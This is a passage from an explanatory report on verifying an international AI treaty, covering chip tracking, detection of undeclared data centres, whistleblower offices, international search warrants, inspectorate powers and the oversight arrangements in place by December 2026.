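Short answers protect secrets well but make it harder to investigate anything unexpected. If a test fails, an inspector will want to know why, and each extra detail reveals more about the model. To contain those details, inspectors could live on site with restricted contact with their own governments. AI systems might eventually investigate instead, since the host could wipe their memory afterwards, but Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when they would be reliable enough.

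The locations of data centres are sensitive too, because an enemy could use a declared list to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union still told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### How soon the methods could be ready

The first column of estimates below comes from Scher and Thiergart. The second comes from Ansari's April 2026 review, except for the one-year figure for location checks, which Avellar and Grunewald supplied in September.

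| Method | 2024 estimate | 2026 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and chip counts | Under a year | Usable now |
| Location checks by signal delay | 2–4 years | About a year, but strong protection against tampering needs more research |
| Secure processors beside or inside chips | 2–5 years | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread widely |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | Under a year | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative if built into chips |
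| Comparing power use with recorded signatures | Under 2 years | Rough detection usable now, identifying AI work near-term |
| Re-running sampled work | 1–5 years | Still needs research |

Much of the disagreement over location checks comes from different assumptions about the opponent. Avellar and Grunewald wrote about smugglers and exporters, and counted a method as useful if it made cheating more expensive. Scher and Thiergart considered a state that has the chips in its own buildings and spends billions of dollars on defeating the checks. The longer estimate is safer for an agreement between rival powers.

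The figures for secure processors differ partly because they measure different things. A working design is of little use until most of the world's chips have it. Ansari's figures, which come from an earlier study, would put widespread use between late 2031 and 2034 if development had started when his review appeared. Even so, a feasibility review can go out of date quickly. Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power monitoring would wrongly report training, and both of Kimpson's papers measured this within eight months.

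The sources also disagree about how much inspectors could verify today. Baker and colleagues expected that a host could get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress, and thought the layers that rely on people would be ready soonest. Ansari found that the methods most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, and expect a combination of inspectors, cameras, sensors and re-running to be enough at declared sites.

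Koopmanschap and Barten's optimism depends heavily on requiring the host, as a last resort, to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors cannot establish. Inspectors can confirm with a power meter that the chips are off. This would work technically, but they leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and a government would be very reluctant to turn off computers that its hospitals or banks relied on.

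Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors more access as a less drastic substitute for missing technology. Inspectors who can read the code and watch it run do not need a secure processor to know what a chip is doing, though they would need help to be sure they were seeing the real code. A host could therefore show inspectors its secrets now or pay for equipment that would protect those secrets later, and if it refused both, it could still switch the chips off.

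## Finding undeclared AI work, and the powers an inspectorate would need

A government could evade inspection by leaving some of its chips out of its declaration. Power meters and random samples at declared data centres cannot detect chips in an undeclared warehouse. The IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991 for much the same reason.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three jobs: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, keeping new chips from going unmonitored, and finding hidden chips that already exist. The proposals they compared concentrate on chips inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because it gets harder as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks.

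### Counting chips from the factory

Advanced AI chips are easier to track than most goods because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms supply the fast memory they use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that this supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item under nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three companies that can do them.

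Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, because states could halt production at a handful of plants if the tracking failed. They assess only whether that is technically possible, not the politics of stopping one of the world's most valuable industries. Some of the records would also belong to states that might later be accused. China's SMIC, for example, makes advanced chips, and inspectors would have to check its sales ledger like any other declaration.

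Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI, whose estimates Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch's survey of large data centres located only 15 per cent of the chips. An inspectorate that could read private sales records could trace more, but Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

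#### An illustrative account

Suppose manufacturers have made 10 million chips, and the records of where they went are accurate to within 1 per cent. As many as 100,000 chips could then be unaccounted for even if nobody broke the agreement, because honest companies could lose track of that many through typing errors, resales and broken chips thrown away without paperwork. As with Iraq's old weapons, such a gap would be very weak evidence of guilt, because it would probably appear whether or not anyone had cheated.

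What those chips could do depends on the agreement's limit on a training run. The table assumes that each chip is as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum.

| Training limit (operations) | Time 100,000 missing chips need to reach it | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Power those chips draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 320 | 0.3 megawatts |
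| 10^25 | 3 days | 3,200 | 3 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 29 days | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 9½ months | 320,000 | 320 megawatts |

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that set a fixed ceiling on training: one at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. A 1 per cent error in the chip account would be tolerable under a ceiling of 10^27, since the missing chips would have to run for most of a year to reach it, but it would make a ceiling of 10^24 almost meaningless.

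Better records would help. Unlike plutonium, chips have individual serial numbers, so inspectors can ask the last recorded owner of a missing chip what happened to it. The distribution of losses also matters, because a single buyer missing 5,000 chips needs to explain where they are, whereas the same number lost one each by 5,000 buyers is probably carelessness. Even so, an error of only 0.1 per cent could leave 10,000 chips unaccounted for, enough to perform 10^25 operations in 29 days.

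### Satellite images and power records

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, if nobody has tried to hide it. Such a site is recognisable by its cooling equipment. It can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which is very unusual on such a small building. A 1,000-chip site can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-chip site fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

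The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study. Its image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies with sharper images may do better.

Power companies' records might reveal a smaller site, because a data centre uses nearly as much electricity at night as during the day, but so do smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. A site with 100 chips uses about as much as a mid-size commercial customer, of which there are millions. If a search wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million customers, inspectors would have 10,000 innocent buildings to rule out. The records also belong to utilities in the suspected state, so inspectors would need that state's cooperation to see them.

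A 90-day run that broke a limit of 10^26 operations would need a site of about 32 megawatts, which satellites would probably detect. If the limit were 10^25, a 90-day run could break it at a site of only 3 megawatts, which could be mistaken for a hospital. A violator could also use fewer chips for longer. About 8,000 chips could reach 10^26 operations in a year at a site too small for satellites to detect reliably.

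A state could make the chips harder to find by putting them in a tunnel, or inside a steelworks that already has large power lines and cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a fixed limit would permit increasingly dangerous models. Negotiators would probably have to lower the limit over time, but each time they did, more of the possible violations would be too small to detect.

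### Intelligence and interviews

Foreign intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and trace payments for chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START expressly allowed each side to monitor the other with its own technical means and forbade interference with that monitoring. An AI agreement could do the same. But intelligence reports are better for deciding where to look than for proving what is there, as Curveball's stories about Iraq showed.

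Interviews suit AI work fairly well because the relevant experts are few. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI research. Inspectors could ask each of them what they have worked on since the agreement began, and compare the answers with travel, payroll and chip records. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against abuse. But that would put an official of the accused government back in the room, which would spoil many of the interviews that matter most. Holding the interview abroad, and bringing the researcher's family along, would protect the witness better. An independent lawyer could watch for misconduct by the inspectors.

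Scher also lists lie detectors, while acknowledging that scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening. A failed test might justify more questions, but it should never appear in a finding.

### Whistleblowers

An insider can report a secret project that no satellite could see. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what motivates such people, using a random sample of 30 cases from two public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, but none was about AI.

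At least 27 of the 30 were insiders, mostly mid-level employees or executives. At least 26 seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, ten partly from a grudge and eight partly for money. Between 17 and 20 suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Many also had to overcome a fear that nobody would act on what they said. Half first reported inside their organisation, but at least 25 eventually reported outside it. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

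Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office:

- It should pay whistleblowers a large share of any fine, perhaps more than the 10 to 30 per cent that the US financial regulator, the SEC, pays.
- Fines should be high enough to cancel out the gain from breaking the rules.
- The law should forbid employers to retaliate.
- People who face threats of violence should get witness protection.
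- People should be able to report anonymously, through a lawyer or a website.
- The office should protect their identities against hackers.
- It should have enough staff and money to sort through the tips.
- It should make itself known through publicity and compulsory training.
- It should earn trust, for instance through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
- It should advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

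An inspectorate would need enough staff to review the tips it receives. If it ignored a true report, it would lose that case and also discourage the next person from coming forward. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in 2024 and rewarded 47 people, and critics say the 30 to 50 employees who sort the tips are far too few.

The case for rewarding whistleblowers rests mainly on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record. Only four people in the 30 cases sampled used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample can hardly show whether rewards work. It is better evidence that retaliation is common, although famous cases may involve more retaliation than obscure ones. Nearly three-quarters of the cases happened in the United States, where a whistleblower risks a career or sometimes prison, and someone exposing a secret military project in a dictatorship might risk far more.

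Everyone in the sample also spoke up, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often people who see a violation stay silent. An inspectorate would need that figure to interpret a lack of tips. Suppose 500 people know about a secret data centre and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99 per cent. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to 39 per cent. If only 20 people know, each with a 1 per cent chance of reporting, it is 18 per cent.

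Tips may also come too late. At least 20 of the 30 made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is quick for corporate fraud, but a forbidden training run could be over in three months.

An international office would have to change parts of the scheme. States seldom pay fines to inspectorates, so the office might have no fine to share, and members would need to set up a reward fund in advance. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum is probably worth more than money to somebody who works on a secret government project.

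### Research that needs few chips

Some proposals would restrict research as well as training, because better methods let developers build a more capable model with the same chips. Scher, who helped draft one such agreement, examines how inspectors could check compliance. He cites a study which found that about half of the technical innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight chips fit in one server and draw about as much power as an electric shower, and Scher knows of no method that could find all such servers.

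He lists 28 possible measures. Some are meant to find secret projects, others to monitor known AI companies and their chips, and a few only to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. For secret projects, he has the most confidence in whistleblowers and intelligence. For known companies, he prefers automated checks, such as software that scans all the research code and reports to inspectors only whether it contains something forbidden.

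The most promising idea relies on the fact that many methods that work in small experiments on a few chips fail on thousands. Somebody who had made a discovery in secret would eventually want to use it in a large training run, and inspectors would be monitoring most of the large data centres. The inspectors could require developers to submit their training code and look for methods that nobody had declared or published. An unexplained new method would be good evidence of hidden research, though an honest engineer might have only just invented it. The check would not work against a state that also had a large secret data centre.

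#### International search warrants

Scher also proposes search warrants for properties, files and computers, because researchers usually leave behind notes, code and results. National police might be lenient with their own country's laboratories, and foreign inspectors might abuse the power, so an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, would have to approve each search. The searches could follow the chemical treaty's model of short-notice inspections that the host may not refuse, to keep local officials from warning the suspects.

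The host would have to consent to the judge when it joined the agreement, because a state already under suspicion could block every search by rejecting every candidate. The judge would also need a standard of proof. Reasonable suspicion, the lowest standard UN commissions have used, would suit a decision to search. A tip from an insider plus a matching gap in the chip account might be enough for a warrant. A public finding of violation should require a higher standard.

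Such warrants carry serious risks. An inspector who copies a researcher's laptop may also get trade secrets, private messages and the names of political allies. Scher warns that governments could misuse several of his measures for repression and surveillance. A warrant could reduce these risks by limiting the search to named files or a specific question, and independent technicians could filter the material before inspectors saw it. But a government that already persecutes its scientists might welcome an international excuse to search them, so the judge should also be able to punish abuse by the local police.

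Nobody could enforce the warrants fairly without a clear definition of forbidden research, which Scher deliberately leaves open. A method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may also help train a dangerous one. If two competent engineers would disagree about whether an experiment broke the rules, finding the experiment would not establish a violation.

Automation could make secret AI research much harder to detect. Such research currently needs chips and experts, and the experts could reveal it. Once AI systems can do most of the work, a project may need only the chips and a few trusted people. Scher remains uncertain how easily states could verify a research ban. A limit on large training runs is a much better basis than a research ban for an agreement that inspectors have to check.

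### The powers a body would need

Better detection will not help much if a suspected state can stop inspectors from following up on what they detect. Earlier inspectorates had problems at predictable points. An AI agreement could address most of these problems before anyone makes an accusation, though each remedy would require members to give something up.

#### Standing access

When it joined, a state would grant inspectors the right to enter declared data centres at any time and other places at short notice, so it would have accepted these powers before it had a particular secret to protect. Governments will object that foreigners would learn commercial and military secrets. At a declared site, sealed test rooms and short yes-or-no answers meet much of that objection. Permanent inspectors also have a precedent, since the US nuclear regulator has stationed its own at every American nuclear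 power plant since 1978, though they work for the host's government.

Undeclared military sites are harder to inspect. Inspectors could check only whether a building contains a large number of AI chips, by examining the power cables and cooling pipes while the host covers everything else. This would protect most secrets, but it could miss a few hundred chips, and some armies would still refuse.

#### Declarations before any dispute

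Each member would list its chips, data centres and recent large training runs on joining. Inspectors would check the list against manufacturers' sales records while relations were still good. Even a false declaration would be useful if it were detailed, because it would give inspectors something to disprove, as North Korea's did in 1992. This answers critics who might say that the inspectorate would be certifying a false starting point if a state lied and hid chips before the first inspection. The declaration also protects honest states, because a state that had documented every scrapped chip could account for its chips, which Iraq could never do for its weapons.

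#### Sensors and laboratories of its own

An inspectorate that gets all its evidence from national intelligence agencies cannot tell when they are wrong. It would need its own power meters, network recorders and satellite analysts, and trusted computers for rerunning samples of training. Hosts will suspect that the equipment is being used to spy on them, so inspectors could bring two identical devices, let the host choose one to take apart, and install the other.

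Money and staff may be the harder problem. AI companies pay engineers far more than an international body could, and such a body can run short of money when one large member pays late, as the OPCW found. Members could fund the inspectorate with a levy on chip sales. If the 10 million chips in the example sold for $30,000 each, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $300 million. This funding would not depend on a yearly vote, though the few countries where chip companies are based could still withhold it.

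#### A trigger that the accused cannot veto

The accused state and its allies should not be able to stop an inspection. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention come close to meeting this standard. Powerful states may refuse to join because they fear repeated malicious requests. A yearly cap on requests and a fee for frivolous ones would partly address that concern.

But no state has ever requested one, so removing the veto is evidently not enough. The head of an AI inspectorate could start an inspection based on its own evidence, without waiting for a government to accuse anyone. The inspectorate could also visit a fixed number of undeclared sites every year, some picked at random. Inspectors would rarely find anything on a random visit, but these visits would make short-notice inspections routine, so inspecting a suspicious site would seem less like an insult.

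#### A deadline shorter than the time needed to cheat

The chemical treaty allows a host to delay access by five days, which would be too long for AI. With 100,000 hidden chips, a state could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in three days. It could then copy the model onto a few disks, wipe the machines and let the inspectors in. The deadline for access has to be calculated from the training limit and the largest number of chips that could plausibly be missing.

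A deadline of a few hours for inspection may be impossible to meet at a remote site, and haste produces mistakes. The agreement could instead require the host to switch off the suspected machines within hours, seal them with their storage intact, and show by live video and power readings that they were off. Inspectors could arrive two days later. If an hour of one chip's time is worth $2, wrongly switching off 10,000 chips for two days would cost about $1 million, which the inspectorate could reimburse. A hidden site that inspectors could not locate precisely would escape the order, and a host could still remove a disk before sealing the machines.

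#### An agreed consequence for refusal

Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors detect a violation. Iran's case shows why members should decide this in advance, because its referral to the Security Council in September 2026 did not bring inspectors back. Belfield suggests a sanction suited to AI, in which an International AI Agency would certify each country's rules and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This ban could also start automatically when a state refused an inspection and end when it let the inspectors in.

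An innocent state may have good reasons to refuse, and critics could fairly say that the rule would punish it without proof. The ban should therefore penalise the refusal as a separate breach, without declaring the state guilty of secret training. The European Court of Human Rights treats a failure to cooperate in much the same way. A state with a real security concern could avoid the ban by offering another way to answer the same question.

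An import ban is a weak penalty for a country that makes its own chips or controls the companies that design them. For the United States, and increasingly for China, the realistic consequence would be that the other members no longer had to keep their own limits. That might deter a state that feared a race, but it could also end the agreement over a single refusal. Suspending the limits in steps would leave some time to repair the damage.

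### What exists in December 2026

No existing arrangement gives an international body these powers over AI. The four main arrangements differ most in who checks and what happens when a party refuses.

| Arrangement | Who can check | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | An outside auditor that each company chooses | Nothing specified |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | Nothing specified |
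| EU AI Act, enforcement powers since August 2026 | The European Commission, for models on the EU market | Fines, and restrictions on selling the model |
| UN Secretary-General's call, November 2026 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |

President Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord sets no qualifications for auditors and no penalties, and it doesn't require companies to publish the audits.

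In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments applied the committee's test to the accord. By law, a company's promises to the committee must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord mostly sets out what companies "should" do, and the official found a definite "will" only in their promise to meet regularly. Outside audits would still be better than companies assessing themselves, but an auditor whom the company pays and can replace is in a weaker position than the OPCW's inspectors.

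The Paris Call includes foreign governments but is no more binding. Early reports counted six countries and ten companies as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, and two weeks later President Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta were missing at the launch. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

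One promise in the Paris Call bears directly on undeclared work. Governments that sign it commit to confidential channels through which AI employees can report serious risks without fear of retaliation. This commitment is close to several of Beri and Baker's recommendations. A government could set up such a channel without waiting for a treaty. The Paris Call does not mention rewards or asylum.

The EU's powers are the only binding ones in the table. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine providers for refusing it access to a model. But the powers apply to companies that want European customers. They give the Commission no right to search for a foreign government's secret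 data centre, and the Act excludes military and national security uses.

The UN's proposal is the broadest and the least developed. António Guterres urged states on 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year that includes independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit was not meant to adopt a treaty or binding rules, as Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* notes, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The UN already has a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly forum for governments, but their job is to assess and discuss the technology.

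The proposal closest to an inspectorate came in September. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing before release and asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Call in November, which mentions the September statement but does not create such a body. The United States and China, whose companies and chips an inspectorate would most need to check, signed neither.
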